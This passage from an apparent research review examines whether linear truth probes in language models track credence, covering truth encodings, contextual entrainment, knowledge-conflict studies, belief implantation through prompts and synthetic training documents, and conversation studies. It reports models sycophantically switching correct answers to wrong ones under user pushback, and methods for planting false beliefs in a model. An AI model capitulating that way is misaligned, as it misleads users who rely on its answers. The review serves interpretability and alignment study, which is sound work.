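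Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Detecting an error would then help a model predict the rest of the text. They checked for this clustering in news articles where annotators had marked each event as certainly having happened or certainly not. About 2.1% of the events had certainly not happened. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

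They then built a small artificial language to see whether this pattern alone would produce a truth direction. Each text has a subject and its attribute, followed by a second subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that works out from the first pair whether the text is truthful saves an average of

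H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the last attribute. The saving is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

The small benefit at 0.99 was still enough for a one-layer transformer to learn the distinction between true and false texts. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate the two kinds of text only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised answer a lower probability in false texts.

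A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. Let g(x) be the attribute that the network has memorised for subject x, let y be the attribute in the text, and let u be the vector that stands for an attribute in the output. After the network reads the first pair, its internal vector contains a term proportional to

u(g(x)) − u(y),

assuming that the two parts have equal weight. The term is zero if the text gives the memorised attribute and non-zero otherwise, so the vector is longer after a false pair. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. This shrinks the rest of a longer vector, including the part that favours the right answer for the second subject, and so makes the prediction less confident. The truth direction therefore arises from a comparison between stored knowledge and the text.

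Real models are similarly sensitive to false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak, each after either two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The probability of the right answer was lower by a factor of about 4.6 after the false ones. When they shifted the hidden states at one layer from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones, this probability tended to rise, even after false sentences.

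This is reasonable behaviour for a system that predicts text, since an author who has made two mistakes may make a third. But errors about other people give little reason to doubt what one already knows about this person's language. If a probe's reading fell too, the probe would be measuring, at least in part, how truthful the text is likely to be instead of the model's credence in the statement. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so their result doesn't show whether a probe's reading would fall.

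The idea could explain some of the response to unrelated facts on the science questions, because the model can often judge whether those facts are true. It predicts that true unrelated facts should make the readings for true and false statements more extreme, while false ones should bring the readings closer together. It can't easily explain the response to gibberish, which is neither true nor false, or to descriptions of an unseen picture, which the model can't check.

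### Words that become more probable because they appear in the prompt

The other explanation does account for gibberish. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, Llama-3.1-8B confidently completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with the right answer, but putting the word "Asia" in front of the sentence raises the probability of "Asia" as the completion.

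Niu and colleagues tested five models, including Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b, on facts such as capitals, currencies and the colour of fruit. Before each question they put a fact of the same type, a fact of a different type or one random word. In every case, the words from the added text became more likely as answers. Their probabilities usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose by as much as a factor of 10 to 100.

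The right answer's score usually fell slightly after irrelevant facts and random words, though not in the one instruction-tuned model. But a fact of the same type as the one being tested could help. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence saying that people in Russia speak Russian, they included "Spanish". So a premise may help a model interpret the question even if it gives no evidence about the statement.

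The sentence's meaning also affected the strength of the effect. Before the question about Greece, the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so contextual entrainment isn't the same as believing the text, but researchers running an experiment with planted false documents could easily mistake one for the other.

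To locate the effect, Niu and colleagues trained a mask to reduce entrainment by switching off as few attention heads as possible (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens). For questions about capital cities, the mask selected 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. With all heads on, the added text raised the average rank of a misleading word it contained from about 1,757th to about 38th among the model's possible next words. With the selected heads off, the word ranked about 1,290th even with the added text, and the model still did well on other tasks. Different types of fact depended on different sets of heads.

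Schouten and colleagues end even scrambled premises with "correct" or "incorrect", the same words the model must choose between when it judges the statement. Entrainment should make the model more likely to repeat whichever word the premise used, which could explain much of the effect of gibberish on the model's own output. The effect of entrainment on the probes is less clear, because they read the hidden state after the last word, and combining the two versions of each statement cancels any shift that is equal in both.

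Niu and colleagues measured only the model's output, so we don't yet know whether entrainment moves probe readings. Repeating the test with the entrainment heads switched off could show whether it does. If the probe stopped responding to gibberish but still responded to relevant premises, its reading would look much more like a credence with a removable source of error.

### Truth probes on statements about a passage

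*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a related experiment, in which truth probes trained on simple statements were tested on answers and summaries based on a passage in the prompt. The training statements had no accompanying passages and covered topics such as cities, inventors and classes of animals. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B with science questions, yes-no questions and short summaries of news articles. Half of the answers and summaries were wrong.

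The probes generally transferred to these tasks, and they usually became more accurate when the prompt included worked examples or listed the possible answers. But some probes became less well calibrated as their accuracy improved, probably because their readings became too extreme. So even when a frozen probe ranks statements correctly in context, the size of its readings may be misleading.

Good performance with a passage doesn't show that the passage changed the probe's reading, because the model may have already learned the answer to a school science question in training. The news summaries are a better test, since the model is less likely to have learned the details of a particular article. But the true and false summaries came from two different collections, so a difference in style might have helped the probes to separate them. The experiment also had no passages that contradicted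 what the model had learned.

Another test put worked examples before multiple-choice questions without passages. The examples were either five correct ones or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones, and the probes performed nearly identically in both cases. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of false sentences that Ravfogel and colleagues found.

The two results may be compatible. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the model's output, whereas the truth probes read layer 12 of 32. Earlier research had found that false examples have little effect on a model's early layers. The AUROC would also stay the same if the false examples moved every reading closer to 0.5 without reordering them.

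The results may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, two of the six in Llama-2-13B, and none in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Schouten and colleagues got most of their detailed results from Llama2-7b, so they may have found some of the incoherence because that model has no consistent representation of truth. But Llama2-13b had larger errors than Llama2-7b in their frozen test, so a model that handles negation better won't necessarily be less sensitive to irrelevant text.

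## Studies of documents that contradict the model's stored knowledge

The sentences in Schouten and colleagues' experiments mostly stated facts or described unseen pictures, so they seldom contradicted anything the models had learned. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge. Conflicts are a harder test for a probe reading, because a credence that starts high should fall by an amount that depends on how good the evidence is.

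### How researchers create a conflict

Researchers first ask the model a question without a document and record its answer, right or wrong. If a small model answers that Paris is the capital of Italy, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) counts that as the model's stored knowledge.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count an answer as the model's own only if the model gives it for several rewordings of the question and also rejects the alternative. They require both because a single answer may be a fluke and a model often agrees with whatever claim a user asks it to confirm.

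Results can mislead if a study doesn't first check whether the model knows the answer. In *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named essentially none of the book authors correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, there was no stored answer for the prompt to override.

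Next, the researcher supplies a document that gives a different answer. The simplest method is to swap a name, as in "The capital of Poland is London." For each fact, Tighidet and colleagues used the three names of the right type to which the model gave the lowest probability, so that it would not produce them from its training alone. This makes the conflict clear but produces implausible claims, such as that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. In a longer passage, the new name may also contradict the rest of the text. A passage explaining that Australia built a new capital because Sydney and Melbourne were rivals for the role makes no sense if "Sydney" replaces "Canberra".

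Researchers can instead write a coherent passage that supports the false answer with its own details. Sun and colleagues also vary how plausible the contradiction is. If a model's stored answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage could contradict it with a plausible cause, such as the planet's gravity, or an implausible one, such as a dance party.

### Whether models follow the document

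Early studies disagreed about how often models keep their trained answer when a document contradicts it. Jeripity Venkata (2026) contrasts two of them in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluent texts that contradicted the trained answer and found that models adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the clues that a swapped name leaves in a passage, but did not test this explanation, since all the false documents in the paper's own experiment were single sentences.

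Results from Fouilhé and colleagues partly support it. In all 31 models they tested, replacing a false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more common, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherence may not be the only cause. Putting a similar amount of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by up to 39 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

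Instructions can matter even more. Jeripity Venkata gave five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents with false sentences about facts such as who directed a film. When told to use only the document, the models gave the document's answer to essentially every question. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave the document's answer to between 6% and 71% of questions, depending on the model.

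Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the prompt included a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the phrasing of the question changed the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points, although their abstract gives a maximum of 80.

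A model's answer is weak evidence about its credence, because a model told to use only the document can report what the document claims without becoming more confident that the claim is true.

In one respect, the answers behave as a credence would. After Llama 4 Maverick had given its own answer, it switched to a false one for 85% of questions about obscure subjects but only 54% of those about famous ones. However, Augenstein's *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which models gave up facts that never change more readily than facts that change often. One would expect the opposite, because a document naming a new prime minister may well report a real change, while a person's birthplace never changes. Augenstein also warns that artificial datasets exaggerate the effect of conflicts, which are rare in the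 documents that search systems retrieve.

### Detecting a conflict or a source

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of a conflict in the model's hidden states. They gave Llama3-8B each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted its stored answer. They trained a logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish the two cases, and tested it on new questions. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers, began to improve around the 8th layer, and peaked at about 90% accuracy around the 14th. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on three sets of questions.

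The probe may be detecting a mismatch between the passage and the model's memory, or something simpler. The main test used swapped names, so the probe could be detecting a name that doesn't fit its passage. One of the other question sets, ConflictQA, has coherent counter-texts, but in the part that Adarsh and colleagues used, the contradicting texts average 82 words and the supporting ones 51, so a probe could detect length instead. Zhao and colleagues also didn't include unrelated documents, which would have shown whether the probe responds to conflict or to a lack of support.

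Zhao and colleagues then trained a second probe, using only contradicting passages, to predict whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own. This probe did best at layers 16 and 17, slightly later than the conflict probe. They suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. When the model followed the passage, its hidden states between about the 20th and 30th layers were also more skewed, meaning that a few large numbers made up more of the vector. The skew might reflect confidence, but it might equally reflect a difference between copying a name and recalling one. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the skew with the probability of either answer.

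Tighidet and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answer came from the prompt or from its stored knowledge, using Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". Phi-1.5 completed this one from stored knowledge, with "Amazon". But when given the false claim that Square made the software for Nintendo's Wii U console, Llama3-8B answered "Square".

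The classifiers were given the outputs of components within each layer, rather than the full hidden state. They were tested on kinds of fact that were absent from training. The best accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing, at layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B and the last token of the relation (the second "by" in the Goodreads example). Accuracy varied with the examples chosen for the balanced dataset, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

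The classifier might also have learned which subjects are familiar, because models generally answered from memory more often when the subject was common in a large collection of training text. As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first token of the prompt, and it did no better than guessing. This control is weak because the first token of a prompt about "The Kingdom of Hungary", for example, is "The", which doesn't identify the subject.

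Even a perfect probe for conflict, or for the source of the model's answer, would not measure the model's confidence in either answer. In the earlier example of a reliable source, a contradiction should lower a credence of 0.95 to 0.68 and one of 0.60 to 0.14. A perfect conflict probe would read 1 in both cases because both involve a conflict. A perfect source probe would predict an answer from memory in the first case and from the document in the second, but it would give the same reading for a credence of 0.68 as for one of 0.99. These studies show that hidden states contain information a model would need to weigh a document against its memory, but not how much weight the model gives to each.

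### How a document changes the truth vector

Adarsh and colleagues measured how documents change the truth vector, the difference between a model's hidden states before a true answer and before a false one. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The statements came from four sources:

- DRUID, which pairs fact-checked claims with evidence
- MF2, which pairs claims about films with plot synopses
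- LegalBench, from which they took claims about whether a bill is relevant to a company
- ConflictQA, which has texts for and against what a model believes

For each statement, they wrote prompts telling the model to support it or to reject it, with and without a document. Let v₀ be the truth vector without the document and v₁ the one with it. The angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = v₀·v₁ / (|v₀| |v₁|),

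and their relative magnitude is |v₁|² / |v₀|². A relative magnitude above 1 means that the document moves the hidden states for true and false answers further apart.

In Llama and Mistral, the angle stayed close to 90 degrees until around layer 9, then fell to its lowest point near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM, the fall began at layers 14 to 16 and ended at layers 20 to 25. The angle then stayed level for most of the data, but in every model except SmolLM it rose again for ConflictQA's contradicting texts and for political fact-checks. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the document and the stored knowledge may still be competing in these later layers.

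Contradicting texts consistently turned the truth vector through larger angles than supporting texts did. The table gives the angles for ConflictQA at the last layer, relative to those produced by random Wikipedia paragraphs of the same length. A positive number means that the text turned the vector further than irrelevant text did.

| Model | Extra angle, contradicting | Extra angle, supporting | Relative magnitude, contradicting | Relative magnitude, supporting |
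|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.1° | −7.0° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +16.2° | +4.9° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5° | −7.9° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.9° | +1.7° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

The irrelevant paragraphs match each text in length, so the greater length of the contradicting texts probably doesn't explain their larger angles. In relative magnitude, though, supporting texts separate true and false answers more than contradicting texts do in three of the four models. The formula for relative magnitude squares the vector lengths, so a value of 1.34 means the truth vector is only about 16% longer.

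Across all the data, relevant documents usually turned the truth vector further than irrelevant ones in Llama and Mistral. In the two smaller models, relevant documents differed from irrelevant ones mainly by separating true and false answers more widely. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less room to represent different contexts as different directions, since their hidden states contain 2,048 or 2,560 numbers rather than 4,096 or 5,120. The study can't establish this, because its four models come from four families and differ in much more than size.

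ConflictQA's texts were also a poor match for these models. Its creators built them around GPT-4's answers, so a "contradicting" text may not contradict anything a model with 3 billion parameters has learned. Getting each model's own answer first would fix this. Adarsh and colleagues also kept only the statements for which a model followed all four prompts. With a document in the prompt, Llama followed the instructions 51% of the time for contradicting texts and 41% for supporting ones, so the averages may cover different statements.

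### Why a rotation is not a change of confidence

The prompts tell the model which answer to give, so the truth vector doesn't show which answer it favours. Suppose a frozen probe gives log odds of 1 before a true answer and −1 before a false one. A supporting document might change these readings to 3 and 1, and a contradicting document to −1 and −3. The readings move in opposite directions, but the gap stays at 2, and the truth vector need not change. A document could also change the readings to 2 and −2, widening the gap to 4, without favouring either answer.

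Adarsh and colleagues compared the geometry with changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False". The angle correlated only weakly with these changes. The relative magnitude correlated more strongly, at 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers for some of the data, but not consistently.

Contradicting documents turn the truth vector furthest, so rotation should distort a frozen probe's readings most for these documents. A 60-degree turn, which halves the log odds, would lower a reading of 0.95 to 0.81. A credence of 0.95 would fall by the same amount after a contradicting document with a likelihood ratio of 1/4.36. A researcher who tested only this statement could mistake the probe's misalignment for a sensible loss of confidence.

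Testing statements with different priors can distinguish a credence update from a rotation. Equally strong evidence should shift a credence's log odds by the same amount whatever the prior, whereas a rotation multiplies the log odds by a constant.

| Reading without the document | After a 60-degree rotation | After evidence with a ratio of 1/4.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
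| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Strong contradicting evidence should also push a credence below 0.5, which a rotation of less than 90 degrees can't do on its own. Another control is to put an unrelated statement after the contradicting document. A false report about Australia's capital shouldn't change a credence that Paris is the capital of France, but a general rotation would pull the probe's reading for Paris towards 0.5.

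Adarsh and colleagues found that steering, or pushing hidden states along the truth direction, reversed nearly all answers in three of the models, with or without a document, though it was less reliable in Qwen. But they derived a separate direction for each condition. Applying the direction derived without documents to prompts that contain them would show whether the direction a frozen probe reads still affects the model's answers.

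The studies by Zhao, Tighidet and Adarsh and their colleagues read the models' internal states but don't compare how far equally strong evidence moves a reading when the priors differ. Jeripity Venkata varied how famous the subjects were, a rough stand-in for prior strength, but recorded only the answers.

Fouilhé and colleagues used a method that could combine the two. At each layer, they applied the model's own output step to the hidden state, a technique called the logit lens, which gives a probability for every possible next word. They then calculated

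log P(document's answer) − log P(remembered answer).

This is the log odds of the document's answer when only these two answers are considered, and computing it requires no trained probe. On average, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Comparing the log odds with and without the false sentence, for facts that the model knows to different degrees, would test whether equal evidence produces equal shifts. The test would need to control for contextual entrainment, since naming London in the prompt makes "London" more probable whatever the sentence claims.

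Researchers have paid less direct attention to the credibility of the source. Augenstein reports that models made more use of evidence from fact-checking sites, but suggests that this may be because the evidence is written in direct and assertive language. References to external sources made little difference. To test whether probed confidence changes with a source's credibility as a credence would, researchers would have to keep the wording the same and change only what the prompt says about the source.

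### False claims stated only in the prompt

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, varied the plausibility of claims while using linear probes. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so it had no stored knowledge that contradicted them, while others were as blatantly false as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

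Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false claim in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 convincing prompts and used the most effective one. The model then applied the false claims in related tasks. For example, a researcher could tell it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then ask it to write code for a smart oven. But the model often abandoned the claims when challenged, and the researchers report that its internal representations of them remained distinct from those of genuine knowledge. They conclude that the model still "knows" the claims are false. Training the model on thousands of documents that assumed a claim was true often produced representations like those of genuine knowledge, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

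The result for prompts is compatible with a credence that gave the prompt little weight, since a system prompt shouldn't persuade a well-informed reader that physicists are wrong about gravity. But a probe that couldn't detect information from the prompt would give the same result. The claims about recent events are more informative, because the model has little knowledge that could outweigh the prompt, so a credence should rise considerably. The most useful measurement would be how much the prompt changes the probe's log odds for each group of claims.

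Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found something similar without a confidence probe. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state in the middle layers will affect the model's final output and translates it into words. In the original Qwen3-8B, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more strongly when the system prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In this comparison, the model was processing responses written by another version that accepted the claim, so the signal could partly have been a reaction to those responses. But the results were similar when they applied the lens to the prompt alone.

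Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of claims, most of them false. Before each document, they put a special tag containing the claim that the document assumed to be true. When they put new false claims in the tag, the trained model acted on them without mentioning the prompt in up to 86% of its responses to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The words for falsehood became about as weak as they were for true claims.

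When the same false statements appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the words for falsehood were weaker than in the original model but stronger than with the tag. The tag therefore worked somewhat like a trusted source, but the model had been trained to accept whatever the tag contained. To show that a model weighs sources as a credence requires, a study would need to find that the model's internal reading changes with evidence about how often a source has been right.

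## Studies of repetition, pushback and role play in conversation

A user who asks the same question twice gives the model no new information about the answer, so a credence in that answer should not change. A user who says "I think that's wrong" gives the model some evidence, since users sometimes know better, but the evidence is weak. If a probe reading changes a lot in conversations like these, something other than evidence is probably the cause.

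### Asking the same question again

Tran tested eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, mainly on short factual questions. After the model's first answer, the user asks for the answer again, agrees with it, challenges it and proposes a wrong answer, or challenges it and gives the right one. Other versions drop either the challenge or the proposed answer. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 200 TriviaQA questions, of which it initially got 119 right and 81 wrong.

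| The user's follow-up | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Challenges, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Challenges and proposes a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| States a wrong answer, with no challenge | 1 | 77 |
| Challenges and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
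| States the right answer, with no challenge | 57 | 10 |

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user named. Most of the losses in the second-to-last row are scoring errors. When the user challenged an answer without naming an alternative, the model's answers mostly got worse, and others have found the same pattern. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback lost about three times as many correct answers as it recovered. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

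Tran's frozen probe was trained to predict whether the first answer is right. It takes as input the last-layer hidden states of the model's current answer. When the user simply asked again, the probe's average output rose by 0.38 for the 81 wrong answers, all of which stayed wrong. On held-out questions, it rose by 0.32.

The model repeated its answer exactly for 67 of the 81 questions, and for these the reading rose by 0.40 even though the statement and the evidence were the same. It rose by 0.32 for the 14 answers whose wording changed, so a change of answer doesn't explain the rise. Both figures come from questions the probe had trained on, but they are the closest Tran's study comes to keeping the statement fixed.

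On held-out questions, the message "Yes, that's correct" raised the probe's reading about as much as a bare request to repeat the answer did (0.324 and 0.321). A credence should rise at least slightly more after the agreement, because it is weak testimony in favour of the answer.

Tran concludes that the probe's reading on this model correlates with whether the model keeps its answer, not with whether the answer is true. This fits the hypothesis that the probe measures commitment to the current answer, especially since the request to answer again includes an instruction to keep the answer unless the model is sure it was wrong.

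The hidden states of a repeated wrong answer did come to look more like those of a right first answer. If the probe had simply stopped working on second answers, its readings would have drifted towards the middle, raising the low readings for wrong answers and lowering the high readings for right ones. But on the training questions, the readings for right answers hardly moved. The average reading over all 200 questions rose by 0.15, and the wrong answers alone account for that rise (81 × 0.38 / 200 ≈ 0.15). A general disturbance is also unlikely, because none of the shuffled-label probes produced a comparable rise on this model.

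Tran tested whether the reading rose because a model finds it easy to produce text it has just produced. The rise in the reading was only weakly related to the rise in the answer's probability, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.27. Tran also tried a more direct test, showing the model its first answer again without the conversation around it, but the recomputed hidden states didn't match the stored ones closely enough to interpret the results.

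The result also holds clearly only on Llama-3-8B, where the probe reading on held-out questions rose by 0.20 after a request to repeat and by 0.12 after agreement. On Qwen2-7B it rose by 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and on Mistral-7B and Phi-4 it fell. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell by 0.10 after a repeat and rose by 0.12 after agreement, and a credence should also rise more after agreement than after a repeat. Most of the analyses are exploratory. Tran preregistered two hypotheses, one of which was that stated confidence would rise when the user pushed a wrong answer. It fell instead, and the other hypothesis missed its threshold. The persistence result was found afterwards.

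### Four confidence measures on the same conversations

Tran compared the probe with three other measures of confidence. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Sequence likelihood is the typical probability the model assigns to each token of its answer,

exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ],

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. For P(True), the researcher asks the model whether its proposed answer is true or false and takes the probability of "true". Unlike Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), it concerns a particular answer.

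The table gives the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200 questions. The last two columns give each measure's AUROC before and after the user challenges the answer and proposes a wrong one. The probe's AUROC comes from held-out questions, but its average changes come from its training questions.

| Measure | Asked again | Told it was right | Pushed towards a wrong answer | Given the right answer | AUROC before pushback | AUROC after pushback |
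|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | +0.007 | +0.002 | −0.258 | −0.003 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

P(True) behaved most like a credence here. It hardly moved when the user asked again, and it fell a good deal when the user contradicted the model. Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed, as it did in every other case, so it seems to respond to the length of the conversation. Sequence likelihood rose after a repeat, as one would expect if words already in the prompt become more probable.

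The fall in the probe's AUROC from 0.848 to 0.649 would not by itself rule out a credence, because a credence that gave weight to a user's false claim would also get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That explanation is harder to defend because the AUROC of P(True) stayed at 0.86 in the same conversations, so the model could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The difference is clearest in answers that switched from right to wrong, where P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. It rose by 0.15 when the model switched to a right answer, so it appears to measure the model's confidence in its new answer. If so, when the user got the model to switch to a wrong answer, the model usually then rated that answer as false, which means the user had changed its answer without doing much to raise its confidence in the new one.

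On the questions it was trained on, the probe gave about the same reading to right and wrong answers that the model took from the user. Its first readings were close to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The reading fell by 0.35 when the model switched to a wrong answer under pushback, and rose by 0.64 when the model adopted a right one. Newly adopted answers therefore ended up at roughly 0.65 if wrong and 0.64 if right.

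The measures rank differently again on calibration. After the user pushed a wrong answer, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38. The error rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for sequence likelihood and from 0.12 to 0.26 for the probe, and stayed near 0.2 for P(True). The improvement in stated confidence means little, since its average was still about 0.3 below the model's accuracy.

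Tran argues that measures which respond to different things can't all estimate a single underlying confidence. That is right if each measure is supposed to reflect only that confidence. But each could instead combine the same credence with its own source of error, such as repetition for sequence likelihood. The disagreement shows that at most one of the four measures is free of such error, but the model could still have a credence.

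Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the exact pattern. In four other models, P(True) also moved by no more than 0.03 when the user asked again, and sequence likelihood rose for all but Mistral-7B. The probe's average over all questions fell for three of the four. No other model family showed the steady drop in stated confidence.

A different kind of reading avoids the problem of changing answers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trains regressors on the hidden states of reasoning models at the end of each sentence of their reasoning, to predict

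log [P(right answer) / P(the user's wrong answer)].

The two answers stay fixed, so this is a log odds between two particular statements, which a test of credence needs. The best regressor, for a model with 8 billion parameters, explained 74% of the variation, and the one for the smallest model explained 48%. The hidden states therefore encode how far a model leans towards the user's suggestion, and not just whether it will give in. But the regressors are trained on conversations in which a user has made a suggestion, with the model's own output probability as the target, so they can't show how a probe trained without pushback would respond to it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no linear direction in either model that usefully predicted whether it would give in, although the same method detected the presence of pushback perfectly.

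### Persistent errors and retrieved sentences

Tran also tested ways to correct the 81 answers that stayed wrong. Asking again up to the fifth turn of the conversation corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

Confidence alone doesn't explain these errors. When Tran let the model decline to answer, it declined on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong and 62% of those it had persistently got right. The probe reading had risen on 79 of the 80 distinct questions in the first group, which includes one duplicate. If the reading were a credence, the model would have grown more confident in answers that it usually declined to give when allowed to.

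In a later preregistered experiment by Tran, the user passes on one sentence from the documents that accompany each TriviaQA question. A keyword search ranks the sentences. Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on questions that each model had got wrong twice.

| Sentence the user passes on | Persistent errors corrected |
|---|---|
| The top-ranked sentence | 22–27% |
| The best sentence that contains the answer | 67–76% |
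| The best sentence that lacks the answer | 2–12% |

A different way of scoring the answers raises the last figure to 16% for Llama-3-8B. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy, from 100% to between 30% and 78%, when Tran gave them to models that had answered correctly twice. A sentence that doesn't mention the answer is at most weak evidence against it, so this is far too large a change for a credence. But the answers alone don't show whether the models became less confident or were only distracted.

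Probe readings after the retrieved sentence could have helped, but Tran reports only how often the answers changed. The experiment already contains much of what a good test needs: persistent mistakes, sentences that usually correct them, and comparable sentences that rarely do. Applying the frozen probe to the original wrong answer after each kind of sentence would show whether the reading falls when, and only when, the evidence goes against that answer.

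Tran checked whether the reading before the correction predicted which errors would survive it. A wrong answer held with higher credence should be harder to dislodge. The reading had an AUROC of 0.39 on Llama-3-8B, 0.49 on Mistral-7B and 0.62 on Qwen2.5-32B, and all three confidence intervals include 0.5. Most errors did not survive once the model was told the right answer, so there were few cases to predict. Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest persistence effect, isn't among the three.

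### Conversations that invert a factuality reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that longer conversations can reverse a probe's reading, not just raise or lower it. Most of their experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and had the model process each one with both possible answers. They then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

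This design keeps the statement fixed, because the researchers supply the answer and can put the same question and answer after any conversation. They summarise the readings with a margin score,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's log odds, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe rates the non-factual answers as more factual.

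Suppose a probe gives log odds of 2 to the answer "No" and −2 to the answer "Yes". This question then adds 4 to the margin. If a conversation changes the two readings to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. If we treat the readings as credences, the probability of "No" has dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. The log odds of "No" have fallen by 3, so for the drop to be justified, the conversation would have to be e³, or about 20, times more probable if the right answer were "Yes" than if it were "No".

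Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt that contains no evidence. The user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gives two such answers. After this exchange, the margin for held-out science questions turned negative. The direction evidently tracked something like the answer the situation called for, which in ordinary conversations is also the true answer. Jayabahu's first probes had the same problem.

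They therefore retrained the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to track factuality in both. They applied this more robust probe to two conversations that they replayed to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

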